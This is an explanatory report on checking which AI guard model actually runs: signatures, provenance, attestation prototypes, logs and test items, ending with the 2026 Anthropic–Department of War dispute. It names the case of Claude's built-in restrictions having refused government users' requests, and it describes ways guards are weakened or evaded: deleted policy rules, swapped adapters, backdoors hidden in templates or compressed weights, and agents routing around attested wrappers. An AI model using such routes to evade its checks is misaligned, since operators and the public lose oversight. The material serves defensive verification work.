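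Most operators would download an open guard from Hugging Face, which has long let publishers sign their uploads with their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of the site's models used this option. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the site's own protections as scans for malware, unsafe file formats and leaked passwords or keys. None of these scans would show that an adapter comes from the company named on its page.

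Some vendors sign adapters. IBM's *Granite Core Library* contains three families of LoRA adapters, including one that judges whether an answer meets a set of requirements. Each adapter has its own signature, which covers its weights, its settings and a file that describes its inputs and outputs. IBM also supplies its guard as an adapter, in the *Granite Guardian Library*, but that library's page gives no instructions for checking a signature. The files may still be signed, but a user who relied on the page wouldn't know to check.

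NVIDIA and IBM sign models but leave users to check the signatures. NVIDIA's serving software automatically compares downloaded files with expected checksums, which detects damaged downloads but not tampering by an attacker who can change both the files and the list of expected values. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure in which the user finds the model's version, downloads the files, signature and certificate, and runs a command.

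*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) also found that enforcement is still manual in serving systems in general. It identifies one partial exception, a Sigstore component that Red Hat includes in a product for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. The component checks a model before the application starts, but only if someone has labelled the application for checking, so a guard without the label would start unchecked.

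The tools are also still changing. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* calls model signing "an experimental feature" and has users install version 1.1.1 of the OpenSSF tool. Red Hat's build of the tool, which PyPI (2026) lists as version 1.0.1 from April 2026, is labeled "Tech Preview". IBM's instructions for the Core Library are inconsistent. The command on its security page uses a DigiCert certificate, while the command on the library's own page uses Sigstore and an IBM email address. At least one of these would probably fail on genuine files, and users who see that happen may start to ignore the warnings.

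### A sample record for a guard

A signature on the base weights doesn't cover the policy, the threshold, or an adapter that the operator loads later. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes partial signing as common practice on open model hubs, where people keep editing templates and settings after the publisher has signed the weights. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, found that a chat template packaged with a model can carry a backdoor while the weights stay unchanged. Signing the whole release and checking the signature each time the model runs would have stopped the attack in *Conjunctive Poisoning*.

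The record should therefore cover the guard's whole configuration. Here is how a bank might fill one in, with invented entries and hashes cut to their first few characters.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | Vendor's 8-billion-parameter guard, hash 3f9a…, vendor's signature checked |
| Adapter | Banking adapter, version 7, hash b214… |
| Prompt template | Version 3, hash 90ce… |
| Policy | Version 12, 41 rules, hash 5d07… |
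| Threshold | 0.30, and no request may change it |
| Code that reads the verdict | Release 5.2, hash e681…, blocks unreadable verdicts |
| Test results | Missed 310 of 4,500 violating items and flagged 220 of 10,000 permitted items, test set hash 77ab… |
| Policy used to label the test | Version 12 |
| Approvers | Head of fraud prevention and a safety reviewer, 3 November 2026 |

OMS reserves space for custom entries like these, although its developers said when they published the specification that support for them was still to come. Without waiting for that support, the bank can write the entries in a text file, put the file in the same folder as the weights, template and policy, and sign the folder. The ordinary manifest then includes the text file's hash.

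The signing tool treats that text like any other file, so the software that starts the guard has to read it and refuse to run with any other values. If the threshold actually used is set in an application's settings, or is sent with each request as in Wang and Li's system, the signed 0.30 only records what somebody intended.

The next table shows which changes two checks would detect. One compares only the base weights with the vendor's signature, and the other compares everything in use with the bank's record.

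| Change | Check of base weights | Check of whole record |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the base weights | Detects it | Detects it |
| An engineer merges an adapter into the base weights | Detects it | Detects it |
| An engineer loads a different adapter | Misses it | Detects it |
| Someone edits the prompt template | Misses it | Detects it |
| Someone deletes the rule against fraud | Misses it | Detects it |
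| Someone raises the threshold from 0.30 to 0.70 | Misses it | Detects it |
| A developer lets unreadable verdicts through | Misses it | Detects it |
| Both approvers sign a weaker policy | Misses it | Misses it |

Merging an adapter changes the base weights, so even the simpler check fails, though it can't tell the bank what the change does.

Convenience settings can reopen some of these gaps. Version 1.1.0 of the OpenSSF tool added an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. An operator might turn it on because log files keep causing the check to fail, but the check would then also pass if somebody added an adapter to the folder.

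IBM's signature on an adapter covers the files in that adapter's folder, and the base model has its own signature. Both signatures can be valid even if nobody has tested the adapter and base model together. The signer of the combined record vouches for the combination, which nobody else can do.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) raises the practical objection that each fine-tuning run requires a new signature, and that the number of combinations grows quickly because systems can combine models, adapters and templates from several parties while they run. An operator with four adapters, three templates and five policies has 60 possible guards, but it needs to sign only the ones it uses, which it ought to have tested anyway. A system that assembles a new combination for each request is harder to control, and the operator may have to give up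 some of that flexibility in its guard.

### Compressed copies of a signed guard

To save memory, operators often run a quantized copy of a model, which stores each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. The copy is a different file, so its hash won't match the one in the vendor's manifest. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studied whether an outsider could repeat the quantization and get exactly the same file, which would connect the copy to the original weights.

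They examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a popular format for such copies. None recorded enough information, mainly because GGUF has no place to record the environment in which the publisher made the copy, including the compiler and its settings. Different processors and compilers round numbers slightly differently, which can change the stored weights.

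Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. The published information was not enough to reproduce any of the files in the main 4-bit format. Once they worked out a missing compiler setting and, for some models, how the publisher had compressed each part, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one type of processor and five on another. They also found a non-default compiler setting that gave identical files on all the machines they tested and raised a standard measure of prediction error by only 0.06%.

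Without an exact match, a reviewer has to decide whether a difference is innocent. Liu and Tsai calculate that about two million small random edits to a model with 1.5 billion parameters could pass as ordinary variation between computers. Targeted edits are more worrying, because small ones that passed all their statistical checks changed the model's next word in two of three trials. Liu and Tsai didn't test a guard, but many guards give their verdict in a single word, so the result is a reason to insist on an exact match.

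A signature on the compressed file wouldn't prove that whoever made it left the guard otherwise unaltered, because that person could sign a tampered copy just as easily. The operator can instead check the vendor's signature, compress the weights itself and put the new file's hash in its own record. It should then run its acceptance test on the compressed guard, because researchers have prepared weights that behave badly only after compression, and repeating the compression exactly would reproduce the bad behaviour.

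### What provenance adds

A hash identifies a guard but doesn't show how it was made. A provenance record names the parent model, the training data and the process. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), known mainly for its standard on the origin of images and other media, has extended its guidance to models. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as "ingredients" of an adapter, and the record can identify each one by its hash.

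A running guard needs both the base model and the adapter, and C2PA allows two ways to record this. The operator can list the adapter as a fine-tuned model, but readers must then know that it can't work without its base. The operator can also list the two as an ensemble, meaning models that produce an output together. This is clearer but names the base model twice. C2PA has not yet published guidance on ensembles, so an operator that combines several adapters in one guard has to choose its own convention.

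Provenance records are most useful after something goes wrong. Suppose the bank learns that an outsider poisoned one of its datasets in March. It can use the records to find every adapter trained on that dataset, along with any adapters that other teams built on top of those. Otherwise, it would have to rely on people's memories or suspect every guard.

All this depends on honest statements. The signature on a false provenance record is as valid as the signature on a true one. Outsiders can check some statements more easily than others:

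- Anyone with the test items and the guard can repeat the test.
- Anyone with the named base model can subtract its weights from a merged guard and see whether the difference has roughly the rank that the record gives for the adapter.
- Almost nobody can check from the finished weights that the operator trained on the dataset it names and on nothing else.

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a partial remedy for training data. The trainer publishes a short value that commits it to a list of training examples, and can later prove whether a particular example is on the list without revealing the rest. A bank could use this to show that a customer's messages were not on the list for its guard. The proof covers only the list, so a dishonest trainer could commit to one list and train on another.

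Proofs that cover the training itself would close that gap. Some existing methods require the trainer to give the verifier the whole dataset, which a bank could hardly do with its customers' messages. Others keep the data secret but need so much computation or such large proofs that nobody had shown they could work for large models when Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote in 2025.

Timing affects how much a record can prove. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again on publication, because an insider could alter it in between. If the bank signs its adapter only at deployment, the signature can't reveal a change someone made the week before.

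### Valid signatures on weakened guards

CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Guards pose a further problem because the signer may want the guard to be weak. Suppose the bank's managers are tired of complaints about blocked transfers, so they write policy version 13, which leaves out the rule against helping with fraud. Both approvers sign it, and every later check passes.

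If the bank relabels its test under version 13, the correct answers change with the policy, so the results may look no worse. The sample record therefore names the policy used to label the test. A second set of results, scored against labels from a policy the operator can't change, would show how many more harmful requests now get through.

Signing still makes it harder for the operator to misrepresent an earlier policy. If the bank entered the record in a public log, it can't claim after a fraud case that version 13 still contained the missing rule, because text containing that rule would have a different hash. The log needs to hold only the hash and the signer's identity, so the policy can stay private until a court or regulator asks for it. A log controlled only by the bank would be weaker evidence, since the bank could replace it.

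The operator could also sign a good guard but run a different one. Ruling this out requires evidence from the machine that ran the guard, not just the signed record.

### Approval, allow-lists, revocation and rollback

A signature has no effect until somebody decides which signatures to accept. Four controls can build on it, each aimed at a different threat.

| Control | Threat it answers | Threat that remains |
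|---|---|---|
| Approval by two parties | One careless or dishonest employee, or one stolen account | Both parties agree to weaken the guard |
| Allow-list | Someone loads a guard that nobody approved | A bad guard gets onto the list |
| Revocation | People discover a flaw after approval | Systems that don't check for revoked guards |
| Rollback | A new guard fails in use | Weaknesses in the older guard |

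Two people can approve a guard by signing the same manifest, because an OMS signature is stored in a separate file and leaves the model's files unchanged. The standard commands check one signature against one identity, so the operator has to add its own rule that the guard starts only if both signatures are valid. This rule protects little if one administrator can reset both people's passwords, or if the second person signs whatever the first one sends. Requiring two signatures can restrain the operator itself only if one signer is independent of the operator, which depends on who holds the signing keys.

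CoSAI suggests that organisations accept signatures only from identities they trust, but that rule is too loose for a guard. IBM signs many models, so accepting anything signed by IBM would let an intruder replace the guard with an ordinary chat model or an outdated guard. An allow-list of the approved records' exact hashes is stricter, but the operator has to update it at every change, including changes to a threshold, and will be tempted to relax it if guards change daily. The list also needs protection, since anyone who can edit it can approve a guard.

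Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce the need to revoke stolen keys, but they don't revoke a bad model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that anyone can still verify a signature after its certificate expires, because the log shows that the signer made it while the certificate was valid. If the bank discovers a backdoor in adapter version 7, the adapter's signature therefore stays valid. The bank has to add the adapter's hash to a blocklist and use its provenance records to block anything built from that adapter.

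Most of the checks described above happen when the guard starts. A revocation therefore won't affect a running guard until it restarts, unless the software also checks the blocked list at regular intervals. The operator needs to decide in advance what happens if the software can't reach that list. Stopping the guard could interrupt the whole service, but keeping it running would let an attacker defeat revocation by cutting the connection.

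When the bank revokes a guard, the quickest way to replace it is usually to roll back to the previous approved version. The bank should restore that version's whole record, including its threshold. Nobody has tested the old adapter with the new threshold, and because two adapters can give the same text quite different scores, a threshold of 0.30 may be strict for one and loose for the other.

An intruder who knows of a weakness in last year's guard could reinstall it without forging anything, because its signature is still valid. To prevent this, the operator can limit the allow-list to the current guard and one tested fallback. The operator should retest the fallback whenever the policy changes, because a new rule may depend on categories that the older adapter was not trained on.

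## Proving which guard ran in a deployment

A signed manifest looks the same whether the operator runs the approved guard, a weaker one or none, and a customer who sees only an answer in a chat window cannot tell the difference. Some processors can produce evidence of which program they loaded, and a 2026 prototype uses that evidence to prove that a guard checked a particular answer.

### How protected hardware identifies a program

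A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts the TEE's data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation. This protection is meant to hold even if an attacker or the machine's administrator controls the operating system.

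Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program a TEE loaded.

1. When the machine loads a program f, the hardware hashes it. The result, m, is called the measurement.
2. The program asks the hardware for a signed document that contains m and a short value d, which the program supplies.
3. The hardware signs the document with a key that the operator can't read. Certificates link this key to the hardware's maker or to the cloud company.
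4. The outsider checks the signature and compares m with the value expected for the approved program.

In symbols,

m = H(f)

σ = Sign(hardware key, (m, d))

If the operator changes one line of the program, m changes and the comparison fails. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the TEE's design, how current the list of expected values is, and trust in the hardware vendor.

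Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it behaves well, so somebody still has to read the code. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that a TEE does not by itself stop a program from sending data over the network or writing it to disk.

### A proof for each answer

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to guards to expose operators that advertise a guard but skip or misconfigure it. Operators usually want to keep their agents secret, including the instructions they give the main model, so the design splits the software into a public part and a private one.

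The public part is a wrapper program that contains the guard's code and settings. The TEE loads and measures the wrapper first, and the operator then passes its private agent into the TEE. Because the agent arrives after the measurement, it doesn't affect m. The wrapper intercepts the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs and applies the guard to them. For an input x and a response r, it calculates

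d = H(x, r)

and has the hardware sign d together with m. The project's web page, Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describes the user's check:

1. Get the signed document, which users of the demonstration do by sending a command in the chat.
2. Check that the signature leads back to the hardware platform's certificate.
3. Compare m with the expected value, taken from the operator's released program or from a copy built from the public source code.
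4. Hash the response and compare the result with the value in the document.

If everything matches, the response came from that wrapper, with that guard in it. The user can check this offline without seeing the agent.

The chat demonstration is slightly weaker than the design because it hashes only the response, so its proof doesn't show which question the guard saw. A response like "Yes, that dose is safe" could be right for one question and dangerous for another.

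### Delay, cost and tests of the prototype

Jin and colleagues built their prototype with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. They tested it with two guards, Llama Guard 3 and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Step | Average time without a TEE | Average time with a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
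| Agent's response in the same test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Agent's response in the same test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Producing the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and the user's check took 5. With Llama Guard, the customer would therefore wait about a second longer in total. The times varied a lot between prompts, so the percentages are rough.

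The machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary machine that could run the same agent. That is 18.5 times as much, but still only about $140 a month. Neither price includes the computing for Llama Guard, which ran elsewhere.

The researchers also simulated tampering by altering the guard's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100. The check detected the change every time. These trials show that the cryptography works as intended, but they don't test ways of getting harmful content past an unaltered guard.

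Running Llama Guard elsewhere also left a serious gap in the proof. The wrapper sent each text to the guard through OpenRouter, an outside service that provides access to many models. The measurement covers the code that makes this call. The wrapper can also check that it has reached the genuine service, but it can't verify which weights the service used. If the service substituted a weaker guard, every check would still pass. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

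An operator could close the gap by running the guard inside the TEE. The wrapper would contain the expected hash of the weights and load only weights that match it, so m would cover the weights indirectly. Shiina and colleagues ran a 32-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in its protected mode, so an 8-billion-parameter guard should be feasible, though it would cost much more than the prototype.

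### What a valid proof leaves open

Jin and colleagues warn that their proof should not be "interpreted or advertised as proof of safety". In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. An answer the guard wrongly lets through gets the same valid proof as any other.

A dishonest operator can also design an agent whose harmful answers evade the guard. Jin and colleagues attribute this risk to the guard being public, but publication probably makes little difference to an operator that runs its own guard, since it can study the guard anyway.

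The wrapper may have flaws too. If the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guard without changing m. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text instructions from the operator, which would rule out agents that need their own code.

Each proof covers only one response, so an operator could use the wrapper for customers who ask for proofs and serve everyone else from an ordinary server. Customers could prevent this by rejecting every answer that lacks a proof, but someone using a chatbot to write a fraudulent message has no reason to do so, and the victim never sees the chatbot's answer. The main model's vendor would be better placed to require the wrapper, since it could refuse any request that doesn't come from an attested one, at least if it hosts the model itself.

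Finally, the user has to trust the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in TEEs, some of which require physical access to the machine, so a company quoted by RAND goes too far in calling hardware enclaves "tamper-proof against physical access". *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) excludes physical attacks from what its TEE-based system is meant to withstand, and Shiina and colleagues exclude attacks that infer secrets from timing. An operator has physical access to a machine it owns but usually not to one it rents. With a rented machine, though, the user has to trust the cloud company.

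### An attested guard with a missing category

Suppose the bank from the previous section puts policy version 13, which has no rule against helping with fraud, into an attested wrapper. It publishes the wrapper's source code and loads the program into a TEE. A user asks for a message that would trick a pensioner into transferring money. The guard finds no rule violation, as in Li and colleagues' deleted-rule experiment, and the agent writes the message. The signature is genuine, m matches the published program and the hash matches the response, so the proof is valid.

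The check can fail only if the verifier has an expected value that the bank didn't choose. One way to provide this is to have the wrapper hash the policy P and include the result in the signed value:

d = H(x, r, H(P))

The verifier then looks up H(P) on a list of approved policies kept by someone else.

| What the verifier checks | Version 12, with the fraud rule | Version 13, without it |
|---|---|---|
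| Signature and response | Accepts | Accepts |
| Also m, against the bank's published value | Accepts | Accepts |
| Also H(P), against an independent list | Accepts | Rejects |

The wrapper has to calculate H(P) from the text that the guard receives. If it copied a value from the bank, the bank could supply the hash of version 12. The same requirement applies to the threshold, because a wrapper that accepts a new threshold with each request has the same measurement whether the threshold is 0.30 or 0.99.

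The bank could instead build the policy into the wrapper, so that m covers both. This is simpler, but every software update would also change m, and nobody could tell from the new hash whether the bank had fixed a bug or deleted a rule.

A hash also can't show whether a policy is adequate. *TrustMee* (2026) describes a similar limit in Trustee, existing software for checking attestations. Trustee's approval rules receive only a digest of the policy that governs a software container, so they can't examine the policy's contents. *TrustMee* presents a component that reads the policy and reports whether it follows an approved template. For the bank's guard, a person would have to read version 13 and notice that fraud is missing. That reviewer could keep the text confidential and publish only the hashes of approved versions.

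### Further prototypes and early deployments

KNOX is a prototype designed to let regulators observe an AI agent without seeing its weights. For each user request, it produces an attested manifest of the applicable regulations, expected tool calls and permitted system calls. A monitor inside the TEE compares every action with the manifest, blocks violations and records the result. Several regulators can check this record without trusting the company or each other. A regulator could therefore see which rules the monitor applied, whereas a user relying on an ordinary proof-of-guardrail might not. The attestations add less than 1% to the running time. However, a language model judges whether each action complies with the regulations, and it can be wrong.

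Other projects provide evidence about an agent's actions or about individual responses. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it was authorised to do. A July proposal published through the IETF (2026), an internet standards body, would give each model response a signed receipt linking it to the request, the model's identity and the attestation. A common format would let one verifier check receipts from many operators.

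So far, companies have used TEEs for AI mainly to protect privacy. Shiina and colleagues list a Microsoft service that hides customers' prompts from the provider, along with similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a related system, Private Safety Processing, in which automated models look for misuse across several conversations. OpenAI's staff learn the type of risk but don't see the messages. The announcement doesn't describe a way for customers to check which safety model reviewed their conversations.

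In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the summary of a talk about OpenAI's work in this field, Tetali proposes remote attestation for safety guards but calls the subject "an open area of exploration". The summary lists software updates as one of the difficulties. Each update to an attested guard changes its measurement, so every verifier needs a new expected value and a reason to trust it. No public product yet seems to offer outsiders proof of which guard checked an answer.

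### Logs, test items and inspections

Attestation needs special hardware and the operator's cooperation. The table compares it with simpler kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation with an approved list | A changed guard or policy | Traffic without proofs; the guard's own mistakes | Special hardware, delay, upkeep of the list |
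| Tamper-evident log | Altered or deleted entries | Events that nobody recorded | Storage, privacy, a second party |
| Outside test items | Harmful answers, whatever the cause | Special treatment of testers | Test accounts and regular retesting |
| On-site inspection | Hidden routes around the guard | Changes after the visit | Expert time and access to secrets |

A tamper-evident log usually links its entries in a hash chain. If e_i is entry i, its link in the chain is

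c_i = H(c_(i−1), e_i)

so changing an old entry changes every later link. This is cheap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) sets a target of less than a millisecond per event. But as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, anyone with full control of the log can rewrite it and recalculate the chain, or simply cut off the end, because the first part of a valid chain is itself valid. To prevent this, somebody outside the operator has to keep a copy of the latest link.

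Even then, the log may be incomplete. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that an auditor who has only the operator's own records can't confirm that every action followed a policy, because an unrecorded violation would leave those records unchanged. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents and found that in all of them, only the software that runs the agent writes the record. According to Zhao and colleagues, an earlier version of that study planted 28 omissions and fabrications in such records. A hash chain flagged none, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

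The main model's vendor could keep a second record to check against the guard's log. If the vendor's bills show 1,000,000 answers in a month and the guard's log has 940,000 verdicts on answers, 60,000 answers either skipped the guard or went unrecorded. The comparison uses only counts, so it doesn't reveal any customer's messages.

Shiina and colleagues went further and put the log in its own TEE. Their system, CORDE, records what an agent is about to send to an outside service and sends it only after the log confirms the entry. Across 723 tasks, this added 0.44% to the average time. The baseline also ran in a TEE, so the figure covers only the time added by the log. A guard could likewise hold back each answer until the log contains the guard's verdict on it.

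Outside test items need no cooperation from the operator. A tester poses as a customer and sends harmful requests that the approved guard is known to flag and that the main model would otherwise answer. If a share b of traffic skips the guard at random, the chance that it still blocks all n items is

(1 − b)^n

With 59 test items, a tester has a 95% chance of noticing that 5% of traffic skips the guard. If only 1% skips it, the tester needs 299 items for the same chance. A deleted category is much easier to find, since nearly every item in it will get through.

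Testers who don't have a copy of the approved guard need more items, because they can't tell in advance which ones it would miss. If the approved guard catches 54% of a test set, as Llama Guard did in Jin and colleagues' test, and a weakened one catches 40%, testers need about 107 items for a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false warning. The operator may also recognise testers and treat them differently, or suspend their accounts for sending harmful requests.

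An on-site inspector can look for things the other methods miss, such as a second server that bypasses the guard or an administrator who routinely switches it off. The inspector can also read the policy and ask why a rule disappeared. Some AI companies already let in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment for them. But inspections require skilled people and access to trade secrets, and an operator that knows the date can restore the approved guard beforehand. Unannounced visits would make this harder, but a contract or law would have to require the operator to allow them.

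## The dispute over control of AI safeguards in US military systems

A contract can give a vendor the right to limit or check how an operator uses its model, but a powerful operator may refuse the terms. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, did so in early 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department then labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws that allow it to exclude a supplier from defence work. One federal court rejected the label under one law, and another court upheld it under the other.

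The dispute was about whole models and contract terms, and neither side showed that anyone had tampered with a guard model. But the two sides argued in detail about who could observe, block or change an AI system after delivery, and the same questions apply to guard models.

### What each side wanted

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Department had always included the two limits. In autumn 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that all the Department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

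Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that existing law on surveillance didn't anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. Hegseth told him on February 24 that these concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth signed the formal supply chain risk designation on March 3.

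In a court filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the Department denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. It said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The disagreement was therefore largely about who would decide what the limits allowed. An operator may reject a limit it never expects to reach because it doesn't want someone else to interpret that limit in unclear cases. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Department would have to call them in real time to request an exception. Anthropic denies seeking any approval role in operations.

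No technical mechanism enforced either limit. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. It is the closest thing to a guard in the case, but the court's order gives no figures for its accuracy.

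### OpenAI's agreement

On February 28, a day after Hegseth publicly announced the designation, OpenAI described a different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems. The contract nevertheless allows "all lawful purposes". OpenAI enforces its limits partly by running the models only in the cloud and not on devices in the field, where they might control a weapon. It also retains "full discretion over our safety stack" and runs and updates classifiers to check that nobody crosses the limits. Security-cleared OpenAI staff help enforce them too.

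The published contract text is narrower than the list of limits. It bars AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, so a change in policy might permit more. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The text gives a date for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons but not for Department policy in general, so OpenAI's reading is open to dispute. On March 2, OpenAI announced an added clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired data. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement.

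The classifiers matter more where the contract is loose. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a classifier that flags a use that the Department considers lawful would block the request or only report it to OpenAI. It also doesn't explain whether the Department can test an updated classifier before it takes effect.

This account comes from the vendor and includes no test results or outside check. In an internal memo published by a news site, Amodei dismissed the reported safety layer as "safety theater", but his company was a competitor that had just lost the Department's business.

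### The Department's argument

Michael set out the Department's reasoning in a four-page memo. He argued that the military would depend on a model it could not fully inspect, made by a company, Anthropic, that openly objected to some lawful military uses. If Anthropic decided that the military had crossed one of its limits, it might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation, and people could die as a result. Michael also called Anthropic a "hostile party" with the "motive, means, and opportunity" to introduce vulnerabilities, and wrote that the risk had grown as the company became more hostile in the press.

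The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the Department in the Washington case. It argues that decisions about war belong to publicly accountable officials. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at AFPI, said a company can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

The Department had little evidence that Anthropic had ever interfered. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive also questioned Claude's use in a military operation when speaking to another contractor, but Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

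The technical worry, that a model may contain hidden behaviour, has more support. Lelle's backdoored guard models showed that a model can pass ordinary tests and still contain such behaviour. This risk applies to models from any vendor, however. The Department conceded, as the California court noted, that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so its remaining objection was that it distrusted Anthropic.

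### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on April 22 with the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Anthropic says it has "no back door or remote kill switch" once the Department deploys Claude on a classified network. Its staff can't log in to change the model or turn it off, and they can't operate or see any classifiers or other monitoring there. The model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Department tests before use. Anthropic acknowledges that it can influence the model's behavior before deployment.

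Anthropic adds that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Department's terms. This is a reasonable point about motive, but a company could still object openly first and interfere later.

The technical claims come from Anthropic's own executives, but in California the Department offered no evidence against them and changed its argument instead. On March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from model updates, and the Department's later filings focused on a "poisoned" new version. In the Washington case, Michael filed another declaration listing ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. Anthropic disputed it, saying its engineers could access a deployed model only if the Department granted them access and supervised them.

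### Two rulings under two laws

The two labels went to different courts because Congress requires companies to challenge one of them directly in the D.C. Circuit.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act |
| Decision | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | September 25, 2026, for the Department, 2–1 |
| Conduct covered | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | The same first two, plus "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
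| Does an open dispute over terms count? | No, the law concerns covert, hostile acts | It can, whatever the vendor's motive |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Department acted over a contract term it considered essential |
| Fair process | Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to object |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's behaviour contradicted its stated fear. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also found no sign that the Department had seriously considered milder measures, as the law requires. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his powers by ordering every federal agency to stop using its products, but found the order unlawful on other grounds. She stressed that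 the Department remained free to choose another vendor.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They found "ample support" for the Department's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A vendor builds in such restrictions before delivery, so proving that it has no kill switch doesn't address this point.

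The ruling depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took it to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without bad intent. The test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor is a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Department finds unreasonable. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, so its criticism of the ruling isn't neutral.

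Henderson's warning also applies to guards. If a vendor's guard blocks a request that the Department considers lawful, the guard could count as a supply chain risk under the majority's definition, even if the vendor had disclosed exactly what the guard would block. No court has yet decided such a case.

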